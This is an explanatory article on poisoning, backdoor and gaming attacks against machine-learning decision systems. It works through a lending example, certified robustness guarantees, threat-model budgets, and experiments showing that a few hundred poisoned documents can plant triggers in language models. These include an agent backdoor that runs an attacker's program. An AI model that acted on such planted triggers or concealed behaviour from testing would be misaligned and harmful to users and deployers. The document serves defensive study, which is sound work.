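# Protecting high-stakes AI decisions from poisoned data and strategic manipulation: what can be guaranteed

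## What manipulation of AI decisions means and what a guarantee says

Banks, public agencies and hospitals use machine learning, software that derives its rules from past examples, to help decide who gets a loan, who receives a benefit and which treatment a patient needs. People can manipulate such a system by corrupting the examples it learns from or by changing what they show the finished system about themselves. Researchers in computer security, learning theory and game theory have studied both kinds of manipulation, and for some systems they can prove limits on the harm. Each proof covers only precisely described manipulations and holds only under stated assumptions.

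### A lender with 50,000 past applications

A lender might keep records of 50,000 past applications. Each record contains what the applicant submitted (income, debts, years in the current job, size of the loan) and a label showing whether the borrower repaid. A training algorithm uses these records, called the training data, to find numerical parameters that reproduce the labels as closely as possible. The resulting model is a function that takes a new application and returns an estimated chance of default. The model only estimates risk, so the lender adds a decision rule, such as "approve if the estimated chance of default is under 8%", and can change that threshold without retraining the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes the training stage, in which a developer builds the model, from the deployment stage, in which the model is applied to new cases.

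A high-stakes decision is one whose errors cause serious or irreversible harm to people, such as a wrongly refused benefit, a wrong treatment or a collision. Many lending decisions, such as whether to issue a store card, are not high-stakes. But a family can lose its home if a lender refuses to refinance its loan or approves one that the family had no prospect of repaying.

### Poisoning, backdoors and gaming

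Poisoning means adding, altering or removing training data to change what the trained model does. Suppose a loan broker wants a lender to be lenient with clients who work in long-distance haulage. Over a year he files several hundred small applications from people with that profile, makes sure every loan is repaid on time, and waits for the lender to retrain its model. The new model rates hauliers as safe and approves the broker's real clients, who are poor risks. He does not need to break into a database to do this. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) pointed out in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* that attackers usually cannot reach an existing training set but can supply new records.

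Other attackers only want the model to work badly and don't care which decisions it gets wrong. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) raised the error of a film-review classifier from 12% to 23% by adding 3% poisoned data, even though a filter removed outliers before training. In the lender's file, 3% would be 1,500 records. It is unclear how far this result applies to loans, since classifiers trained on two image datasets in the same experiments resisted the attacks well.

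A backdoor is poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a contractor who prepares a lender's training data could add weak applications for loans of exactly 7,413, all labelled "repaid". The model still behaves normally on ordinary applications, so testing its accuracy on them does not reveal the backdoor. Anyone who knows the number can later get a loan by requesting that amount. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later input, though someone who controls the training code can also plant one. A lender that builds on somebody else's model is exposed to the same risk. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes attackers who publish ready-made models that already contain a backdoor.

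Strategic manipulation, or gaming, requires no access to the training data. For example, a loan applicant who hears that her average balance over the last three months counts might borrow 5,000 from her sister for the quarter, which raises her balance but not her ability to repay. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, which correlates with success until parents fill their attics with unread books. In both cases, the data change while the quality that the decision should measure stays the same. This is gaming even if it is honest and within the rules. An applicant who pays off a credit card to get a better score is not gaming, whatever her motive, because she has improved her finances.

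Security researchers use the term evasion for altering an input to a trained model so that the model makes an error. Evasion leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so every other applicant gets the same decision as before, whereas poisoning changes the model and can alter decisions about people who manipulated nothing. Retraining on clean records removes poison but does little against evasion.

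Gaming happens at the same stage as evasion, and both involve changing an input, but researchers model the person making the change differently. Work on evasion usually assumes a hostile attacker and a limit on how much the input can change. Hardt and colleagues instead assign a cost to every change and assume that each person chooses the one with the greatest benefit net of its cost, called the best response. They also point out that the two sides' interests partly align, since a college and a good student both gain when the student gets in. A lender and a sound borrower also both gain when a loan is approved. The categories overlap over time, though, because a lender that retrains every year uses this year's gamed applications to train next year's model.

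### Where the ideas come from

The earliest work was purely theoretical. In 1985 Leslie Valiant studied learning when each example has a fixed probability of being replaced by an adversary with unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, presented in 1988 and published in full in 1993, asked how high that probability can go before learning fails. Practical attacks began with spam. From 2004 several groups showed that changing a few words could get a message past a linear filter. Biggio and Roli date the field from this work, though it is commonly believed to have started with doctored images in 2014. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues attacked a spam filter through its training data. In 2012 Biggio and colleagues attacked the support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from both classes. In the runs they display,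 adding one crafted image to a training set of 100 handwritten digits raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. *Strategic Classification* followed in 2015 and recast the problem as a game between an institution and the people it judges. Earlier defences had mostly addressed particular attacks, but in 2017 Steinhardt and colleagues computed approximate upper limits on the damage that any poisoning attack within a given budget could do.

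### The four parts of a guarantee

The mathematics varies a great deal, but most results in this field fit one sentence:

*For every manipulation in the set A, the property P holds, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the assumptions S are true.*

For the lender, the guarantee might be that for every way of altering up to 25 of the 50,000 records, the decision on one particular application stays the same with probability at least 99.9%, provided that the lender trained the model with the procedure that the proof covers. The set A comes from a threat model, which states what an attacker or self-interested person can change, how much they can change, what they know and what they want to achieve. The budget is the largest manipulation the threat model allows, here 25 records. A certificate is a proof that P holds for every manipulation within that budget.

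δ is the chance that the guarantee fails through bad luck in something random, such as an unrepresentative draw of training records or a computation that estimates a quantity by sampling. People often misread it as the chance that an attack succeeds or the share of applicants without protection. The words "for every" belong inside the probability statement, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ the guarantee holds against all allowed manipulations at once. It is not enough for each manipulation, fixed in advance, to fail 99.9% of the time, because an attacker who sees the training data first can choose whichever one works on those data.

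Hardt and colleagues warn that their basic guarantee also weakens when an institution builds many classifiers from the same data. If the lender builds ten rules with δ = 0.05 each, it can count only on at least a 50% chance that all ten guarantees hold.

Some definitions contain no δ at all. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, call a prediction robust if it stays identical for every corruption in a stated set. Set side by side, four of these works fill in the sentence quite differently:

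| Work | A: manipulations covered | P: what holds | Probability | S: what must be true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kearns and Li | An adversary supplies each training example with a fixed probability | The learned rule errs on less than a share ε of positive cases, and likewise of negative ones | At least 1 − δ | The adversary's rate stays under a known ceiling; clean examples resemble future cases |
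| Hardt and colleagues | Each person's best response to the published rule | Accuracy within ε of the best that any rule could reach | At least 1 − δ | The institution knows what each change costs |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Adding poisoned records up to a fixed share of the clean data | Average loss on new cases stays under a computed limit | The limit is approximate | Training and test error lie close together; outlier removal barely affects the clean data |
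| Rose and Oprea | Altering a set number of records, and the new input, within set distances | The decision on one input stays the same | Exact by definition; sampling brings in a δ | Training and prediction follow the randomised procedure in the proof |

### How a true guarantee can be useless

For A, Rose and Oprea let the adversary rewrite records but not insert or delete them, which fits an employee with access to the files. The haulage broker instead adds applications. Steinhardt and colleagues modelled additions because systems take in new data all the time, while editing old data would require a break-in. The lender cannot directly apply a certificate for 25 rewritten records to 25 added ones.

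Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, restrict the attacker to changing labels, which would cover falsified repayment outcomes and leave out invented incomes. (The restriction does not even make the sums easy. They prove that finding the exact robustness is NP-complete for linear classifiers, meaning that nobody knows an efficient general method, and they compute lower and upper bounds instead.)

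The budget can also be too small for the attacker. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports certificates for tool calls, the actions an AI agent takes through other software, with 0.5% of the training data poisoned. Its example is an agent that proposes to transfer money to a client. In the lender's file, 0.5% is 250 records. That should be more than enough for one careless clerk's errors, but a broker who files 2,000 applications a year could exceed it.

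A guarantee can cover the wrong property P. Some defences limit the model's average error under attack, but *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Hammoudeh, 2023) objects that such a limit gives no insight into the robustness of any single prediction. If the lender decides 20,000 applications a year, a rise of half a percentage point in the error rate means 100 additional wrong decisions, and an attacker may have picked all 100. Certificates for single decisions show that a decision would not change under attack, but the decision may still be wrong. A model that refuses every applicant, for example, is perfectly stable. The usual measure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test cases that are both decided correctly and certified at a given budget.

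When S is false, the error can far exceed the certified bound. Steinhardt and colleagues studied a filter that discards training points far from the centre of their class. On a task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with 30% poisoned data added, they certified an error of at most 7%, assuming the filter knew the true centres. A real filter has to estimate the centres from data that includes the poison, which lets the attacker shift them, and in that case the error reached 40%. The 7% bound was still correct for the idealised filter. With 5% poison or less, they could certify the realistic filter as well, so whether the idealisation mattered depended on how much poison the attacker could add.

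The case is harder when S is only roughly true. Hardt and colleagues' theorem holds only if the lender knows how much money or effort each change takes for the person making it, and no lender knows that exactly. They tested their method on spam data from a Brazilian social network using deliberately inaccurate estimates, and it still beat a standard classifier once people gamed even a little. That is encouraging, but a lender with inexact estimates is relying on an experiment rather than the theorem.

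### Certified and empirical defences

Most defences in use have no proof that they work. NIST contrasts machine learning with modern cryptography, which often rests on formal proofs of security. No comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms, and developers adopt many protections because they appear to work. Such defences are empirical, meaning that they have withstood the attacks someone tried. Hammoudeh adds that attackers who adapt to an empirical defence often get round it with very little effort.

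Surviving an attack can be misleading evidence of security, as an example from Biggio and Roli shows. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and then attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of the malicious files through. They could not explain this robustness rigorously and guessed that it came from the detector's nonlinear form, but in fact their attack suited linear classifiers and was too crude for this one. Biggio and others then wrote an attack that follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the classifier's output most, and it defeated nonlinear classifiers too. Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that PDF detectors of this kind were vulnerable after all. This example concerns evasion, but Steinhardt and colleagues make the same argument about poisoning. The space of possible attacks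 is nearly limitless, so withstanding known attacks does not show that a defense will withstand the next one.

Trying attacks is still useful to a lender that has a certificate, because an attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case error and a certificate gives an upper bound. With the idealised filter on the 1s and 7s, none of the attacks that Steinhardt and colleagues tried pushed the error above 4%, and their certificate put the upper bound at 7%. If the assumptions hold, the true worst case lies between the two. A wide gap would have meant either a weak attack or a loose proof, with no way to tell which.

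Certificates for single decisions can be loose too. A method is sound if it never certifies a decision that an attack within the budget could flip, and complete if it certifies every decision that no such attack could flip. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims the first general framework with both properties for unmodified training. Many other methods are sound but not complete. When one of these fails to certify a refusal, the lender cannot tell whether 25 altered records could have reversed it or the proof was too coarse to rule that out.

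## Writing down who can change what, and how much

Before a lender can use a certificate, it needs a threat model, which starts with a list of the people who could influence its decisions and what each can access. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025) is the common vocabulary for such lists. It classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so a lender, its auditor and its software supplier can check that they are discussing the same attack. The lender still has to find the numbers for its threat model itself, because NIST does not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept. It also has to add gaming, which NIST's index of attacks does not list.

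### Which stage, and which operation

Someone can manipulate the lender's risk model through two inputs, the file of 50,000 records and the new application. Suppose the lender also uses a large language model to read bank statements and employers' letters. The model's developer trained it on a huge amount of web text (pretraining), then on a smaller set of example answers (fine-tuning), and probably also on records of which of two answers people preferred (preference data). In use, the system may look up documents and pass them to the model with the question (retrieval).

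Different people can change the data at each stage. Anyone can publish on the web. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that an attacker could infiltrate them, though the practicality of this is less well studied. The same paper reports that researchers have also planted backdoors during training on human preferences. Attacking retrieval may take the fewest documents. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per target question. If the lender's system looks things up in a shared folder, the threat model should include everyone who can save a file there.

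At the training stage, an attacker can insert, delete or alter records. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) treats deletion as a separate case, partly because developers sometimes have to remove particular people's data. If several hundred defaulted borrowers got a lender to erase their records, its next model would learn from data in which loans like theirs looked safer. An alteration can affect the features (such as income and debts), the label or both. NIST calls an attack clean-label poisoning when the attacker does not control the labels. The haulage broker is a borderline case, since he can get any of his loans labelled "repaid" by repaying it, but cannot get that label onto a loan that defaulted.

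Researchers count these operations differently. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) counts an altered record as one change, and treats deleting k records and inserting k others as altering k. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) counts the records that appear in only one version of the file, called the symmetric difference. If a clerk changes the income in one record from 30,000 to 45,000, the old record appears only in the clean file and the new one only in the poisoned file, so one alteration counts as two. In these units, a certified radius of 25 covers 25 added applications but only 12 altered ones. A radius of 50 covers 25 alterations, 50 additions, or 10 alterations together with 30 additions.

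The order of the records can also matter. Levine and Feizi treat the file as an unordered set, whereas *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* assumes that poisoning does not change the order of the training records. A contractor who delivers the file could break that assumption by sorting the records.

### What the attacker knows and wants

NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the training data and the model's design and settings, from black-box attackers, who can at most submit queries and see the answers. Grey-box attackers fall in between. A tester has to choose among these, because an attack that requires the full training file is weak evidence about what an ordinary applicant could do. The choice hardly matters for most certificates, because the proof covers every manipulation within the budget, whatever the attacker knows. *Exact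 Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* accordingly assumes that the attacker knows everything, including the parameter values at each step of training. Keeping the decision rule secret is a poor reason to lower the budget, since people may still try to game a rule they cannot see, as *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) assumes they will.

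The attacker's goal determines which property P is worth proving. NIST classes general damage as an availability attack and changing particular decisions as an integrity violation. An attacker can change particular decisions through targeted poisoning, which is aimed at a few chosen cases, or through a backdoor. A limit on average error is suited only to general damage, and a certificate against a backdoor must also cover changes to the new application.

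### Rose and Oprea's four numbers

Rose and Oprea write all of this as a threat vector:

ρ = (m_p, ε_f, ε_l, ε_te)

m_p is the largest number of training records the attacker can corrupt. The features of each corrupted record can move by at most ε_f and its label by at most ε_l, and the features of the new application can move by at most ε_te. Earlier certificates for poisoning typically gave a limit for only one of these numbers. Rose and Oprea look for every combination of the four numbers for which a decision stays the same, because changing one can affect how much of another the system tolerates.

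A change of 5,000 in income can't meaningfully be added to a change of two years in a job, so the lender has to define distance by either rescaling the fields or counting how many changed. The framework allows both. The table below counts changed fields and gives a changed label a distance of 1. Its numbers of records are invented.

| Who | Records corrupted | Fields changed in each | Label changed | Fields changed in the new application |
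| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A clerk who marks defaulted loans as repaid | 25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A clerk who inflates incomes | 25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A contractor who plants the 7,413 trigger | 250 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An applicant who borrows from her sister to raise her balance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The contractor alters the amount and the label on 250 defaulted loans, and an accomplice later changes only the amount he asks for.

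The haulage broker is missing because he inserts records, which this vector cannot express. The vector also overstates what a person can do when his access is mixed. A clerk who can rewrite 10 records completely and adjust only the income in 500 others needs a vector that allows 510 complete rewrites. Certifying a decision against each row separately does not protect the lender if two of these people work together. To cover both clerks at once, the lender needs a vector with 50 records, one changed field and a changed label.

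### Counts and shares

A budget can be a count (250 records) or a share (0.5% of the file). The two are equal in a file of 50,000 records, but if the lender merges with a competitor and trains on 500,000, a budget of 250 records falls to 0.05% of the file, while a budget of 0.5% grows to 2,500 records. The right choice depends on what limits the attacker. A clerk who falsifies records by hand is limited by his time, so a count fits him. A broker who handles one in fifty of the lender's applications will supply more records as the lender grows, so a share fits him better.

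Stating how much an attacker can change as a percentage of the training data has made attacks on large language models look harder than they may be. Souly and colleagues note that earlier work on pretraining assumed the attacker controlled a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%. For their largest model, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be about 155,000 documents of the length they used. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tried. A small percentage can also be a large number of examples. LAION-400M is a public dataset of some 400 million captioned images, so 0.01% of it is about 40,000 images. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* puts the price of poisoning that many at about $60.

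The effect of an attacker's share also depends on which records it is measured against. If the lender's file contains 600 hauliers and the broker adds 300 more, he supplies 0.6% of the file but a third of the records from which the model learns about hauliers. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, suspect a similar weakness in languages with little text online, where an attacker could more easily supply a large part of the data.

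### Applicants are limited by cost

The woman who borrows from her sister changes only her own application, but every other applicant that year could do the same, so a count does not describe her case. She is limited by cost, which she weighs against the benefit of approval when choosing her best response. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* gives the example of people who open or close credit cards and bank accounts to raise their scores, and assumes that each person can do this only to a limited extent.

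The lender therefore has to write this budget as money or effort per person, next to an estimate of what approval is worth. An applicant who values approval at 400 will spend less than 400 in money and effort to get it, and a more valuable loan justifies spending more. People who would pass honestly spend nothing, and those who would need changes costing 2,000 do not try. The people who game the system are therefore those just short of the threshold, and moving the threshold changes who they are. The clerk's 25 records do not depend on the threshold in this way.

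Applicants also affect each other. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) considers people who imitate their peers. For example, a forum post about which card to close could lead hundreds of applicants to make the same change within a month. People can also organise to change what the model learns. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) conclude from theory and experiments that groups making up a tiny fraction of the participants can exert significant control over a platform's learning algorithm. For such a group, the lender needs a limit on the cost for each member, a limit on the number of members, and some idea of how well they stick to the plan. In *Sync or Sink* (2025), a group twice the size of another could do worse than the smaller one if its coordination was four times as noisy.

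### Estimating a realistic budget

Attackers often cannot control what ends up in a training set, so an estimate of their budget has to allow for failed attempts. Graf and colleagues estimated this budget for an attacker who posts automated comments on websites, hoping a language model will train on them. This attacker has no access to the developer's systems and does not know which pages will be visited by a crawler, the program that collects web pages.

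They began with 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the training text for language models, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments in the stored pages with poisoned ones, which were short question-and-answer pairs, and ran a tool that extracts the plain text. The extraction kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments. Finally, they applied the filters that developers use to clean up such text. Rule-based filters kept 28.8% of the pages, a language check kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained, leaving 5.5% overall.

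0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of attempts therefore end up in the training data, so an attacker who wants 250 documents included has to try roughly 190,000 pages. Most attempts fail immediately because the page has no comments. The attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which an automated script could easily do.

The 3.4% probably overstates the attacker's opportunity. In a separate count by the same team, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments let people post without creating an account. If the attacker can use only those, the inclusion rate falls to about 0.03% and the number of pages to try rises to about 820,000. To avoid harming users, Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites. They tested posting on their own copies of WordPress, a common website program, set to allow anonymous comments. Real sites may block bots in ways that can't be seen from a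 stored page. The filters came from one open dataset, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently. I would not trust the estimate to better than a factor of ten, but that is enough to show that a budget of zero would be wrong.

Graf and colleagues simulated an attacker by having a language model rewrite the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the public filters, but survival did not increase significantly.

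Anyone can buy space through an advertising network, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the stored pages, mostly because the slots stay empty until a browser runs the page's scripts. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, three-quarters of the slots held separate frames whose contents do not become part of the page's text, and none of the readable text came from an advertiser. A developer can reasonably leave advertising networks out of this threat model. That conclusion does not cover sponsored articles, which the team did not study.

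The lender can do the same calculation for the broker. Suppose he files 2,000 applications a year and the lender approves 60% of them (the others never get a repayment label). If 90% of the approved loans have an outcome by the time the lender retrains, and 95% of those pass its data checks, just over 1,000 of his records reach the training file, so a budget of 25 records is far too small for him.

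### Common mistakes

A supplier can be a threat even when it is under contract. NIST lists control of source code, including a developer's third-party libraries, among an attacker's capabilities, and warns that suppliers of model technology may add malicious code. A lender that starts from a ready-made language model also takes on the risk that someone infiltrated the model developer's contractors. A certificate for changes to the lender's own 50,000 records does not cover any of these risks.

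Threat models often omit insiders, perhaps because insiders write them. The analyst who prepares the lender's file knows how the model works and can alter any field without submitting applications. With a script, she can change 10,000 records as easily as 10. Only controls such as a log that she cannot edit, or a rule that a colleague must approve large changes, can limit her budget. Without such controls, the threat model should set her budget to the whole file.

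The most tempting mistake is to choose the budget after seeing the certification results. A lender might find that its method certifies most decisions against 25 altered records and then write 25 into the threat model. The certificate would be correct, but the set A would still exclude the broker with his thousand records. The lender can prevent this by fixing and dating the budget, with a reason for each number, before anyone runs the certification. If the budget is 1,000 and the certified radius is 25, whoever decides whether to use the system should see both numbers.

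## Testing how few poisoned records are enough

A budget of 1,000 records matters only if 1,000 records can do harm. To find out, researchers plant known poison in a training set, train a model on it and measure what changes. A cleverer attacker might need fewer records than they did. In the largest of these experiments, researchers use language models, like the one that reads bank statements for the lender, to test whether an attacker needs more poison when the developer trains on more data.

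### 250 documents at four model sizes

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, each model read about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. They ran each of the 24 combinations with three seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training.

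The attack was meant to plant a harmless behaviour, making a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The team gave each model 300 openings from ordinary texts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 50, each token is on average as hard to guess as one of 50 equally likely tokens. If the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

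The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The poisoned share fell by a factor of more than 20 without any loss of effect. Results still differed somewhat between model sizes. Charts published by Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, show that the smallest model reacted last to the 250 documents and ended with a rise of about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the larger ones. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart. For the smallest model, 250 may have been close to the minimum.

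### Count or share

In the main comparison, larger models train on more text. The extra clean text might dilute the poison while the larger model learns from fewer examples, and these two effects could cancel out. The runs with half and double the text separate them by keeping model size fixed. In Anthropic's charts, the 600-million-parameter model began to produce gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of the amount of clean text. This is good evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters, rather than their share of the training text, but it covers only a fourfold range of clean text.

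Fine-tuning is cheaper, so Souly and colleagues could cover a wider range there. They used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Whether the training file held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, between 50 and 90 poisoned ones were enough for a success rate above 80%. They then searched for a formula that fitted these runs and found

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

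where n is the number of examples in the file and β the number of poisoned ones. With no poison the exponent is 1 and the success rate is close to zero. Each further poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, and as the exponent approaches zero the success rate approaches 100%. The size of the file hardly matters. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. The formula is better at this trend than at the actual numbers, since it puts the requirement at 32 to 37 examples when the runs needed 50 to 90. Rounding may explain some of that, and Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same data.

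A lender that fine-tunes a language model on its own correspondence therefore gets little protection from having a large dataset. It also can't treat 50 or 250 poisoned records as a safe limit, because the number an attack needs depends on how the lender trains the model. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments with 1,000 examples, the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20 when the team used a learning rate 16 times higher. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters.

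It is also unclear whether an attacker's budget should be counted in documents or tokens. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who was sure of getting one web page into the training data could make the page longer, which would mean that tokens matter more. The main experiments cannot settle this, because the poisoned documents all had similar lengths. A smaller experiment with a 6.9-billion-parameter model gives some reason to doubt that tokens matter more. Training processes examples in batches and adjusts the model's parameters after each batch. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned samples in each batch, the attack required more of them in total. They suspect that the model has to go through a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned data. If that is right, one very long page would do less than the same text spread over many pages. Until someone tests this, a threat model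 for a language model should state the budget in both documents and tokens.

### A backdoor that survives later training

Someone who attacks a lender probably wants an action, such as a payment, rather than gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a harmful action in an AI agent that types commands on a user's computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to download and run a program from the attacker's address. The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. Each model then went through three stages of clean training, using example answers, preference data, and command-line tasks that software could check. The simulated attacker influenced only the web text and did not know what the later stages would involve.

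One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. People at that company type such paths every day, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything more once the agent is in use. After all the later training, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts with a company path and 10.5% of prompts with the rare characters. Success increased with model size. For company paths, the rate was 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one.

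Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. On general benchmarks after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. After the later training, poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of tries without the trigger. Clean models never issued it, even with the trigger, so the poison must have caused the behaviour.

Allowing 32 tries makes the figures much higher than the chance of success on a single try, which was 50.9% for company paths and 1.8% for the rare characters. If every try had the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

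1 − (1 − p)^32

For p = 1.8% this gives 44%, but Hu and colleagues measured 10.5%. The measured figure is lower because the chance of setting off the backdoor varies a lot between prompts and somewhat between seeds. A few prompts set it off often, and most hardly ever do. The figure for 32 tries matters to an attacker who can try repeatedly, but a lender assessing the risk from one poisoned letter needs the figure for a single try. A tester who can run 1,000 tries will learn more about that risk by testing 1,000 different letters once each than by testing 31 letters 32 times each.

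The seeds matter as much as the number of tries. The percentages above are averages over three seeds. With the rare characters, the three 4-billion-parameter models scored from 3.8% to 20.0% on the 32-try measure. With company paths, the 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, so a team that had trained only one model could have reported either figure.

### 420,000 tokens against 100 million

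At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the agents' training text contained about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, with one random seed each. The table shows results for the largest model in each study. The last column counts prompts with at least one success in 32 tries after all later training, except in the first row, where the model was tested right after pretraining.

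| Experiment | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of training text | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Reliable gibberish |
| Hu and colleagues, company path | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 92.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, company path | 250 | 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0.0% |
| Hu and colleagues, rare characters | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 10.5% |
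| Hu and colleagues, rare characters | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Hu and colleagues, rare characters | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |

Hu and colleagues tested 250 poisoned documents in five runs across the three model sizes, and the final agent never issued the command. This may not contradict the earlier result, because their 250 documents contained only about an eighth as much poisoned text. Each was about 200 tokens long, against an average of 1,680 in the gibberish experiments. Their run with 2,500 documents was closer in total tokens, and it produced a backdoor that worked on 0.07% of single tries.

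The claim that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough has two parts. The first is that 250 documents are enough, which the agent experiments show is not true for every behaviour. The second is that the number needed does not grow with the amount of clean data, which the agent experiments barely test. The closest test is three runs in which models of different sizes, each with its own amount of clean text, were trained on 50,000 documents about the rare characters. The success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from the smallest model to the largest. With one seed per size, we can infer almost nothing about whether the number needed grows. Anthropic had left open whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more complex behaviours. The largest model in either study had 13 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues say the leading commercial models have orders of magnitude more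 than the 4 billion in their own.

Later training may partly explain the difference between the two studies. Souly and colleagues did not put their gibberish models through realistic later training, but they did train some of the German-answering models further, on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the success rate of the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor to below 30%, and similar training brought it almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. These examples directly corrected the planted behaviour. Safety training can also correct a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because developers train models to refuse such requests anyway. They have no reason to train against a download command, or against leniency towards hauliers, unless they already suspect that behaviour.

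Later training can even make a backdoor more active. With the rare characters, Hu and colleagues' largest models issued the command for only 0.4% of prompts right after pretraining, because they had not yet learned to work in the agent's conversation format. After the first stage of clean training, they issued it for 13.1%. A test before that stage would have suggested they were nearly clean.

### Damage without a trigger

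Poison can also make a model worse for everybody. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models get at predicting clean text as the poisoned share ε of their training data grows. In their training runs, the relative rise in perplexity roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a vary with the model's size and the length of training. They prove that a would normally be 2 if the training loss changed smoothly with the poisoned share around a well-defined optimum. Cutting the poison to a tenth would then cut the damage to a hundredth. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, so something less smooth must be going on.

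They attribute this to a model learning a good deal from rare examples. They worked this out in a simplified regression model in which each example carries information about one feature. Clean examples dilute the poison if every feature has many of them, but a single poisoned example can outweigh them if each feature has only a handful. For one typical setting of their model, a is 1 with plentiful data and 0.5 with scarce data, so cutting the poison to a tenth would cut the damage to a tenth in the first case but only to about a third in the second.

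Larger models do not look safer in either the theory or the backdoor experiments. C rose with model size, so a given, fairly high share of poison did more damage to larger models. But a also rose, which makes the damage shrink faster as the share falls, and Halder and colleagues say that very small shares need more experiments. They did not measure backdoor success, so their work can't confirm that a constant number of poisoned records is enough.

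It does suggest why the number of poisoned records might matter for backdoors, and their share of the data for other damage. If a trigger never occurs in the clean data, there are no clean examples to outweigh the poisoned ones, and adding clean text about other things changes little. Neither team has tested this explanation. If it holds, the lender should state its budget for a backdoor as a count and its budget for general damage as a share of the relevant records.

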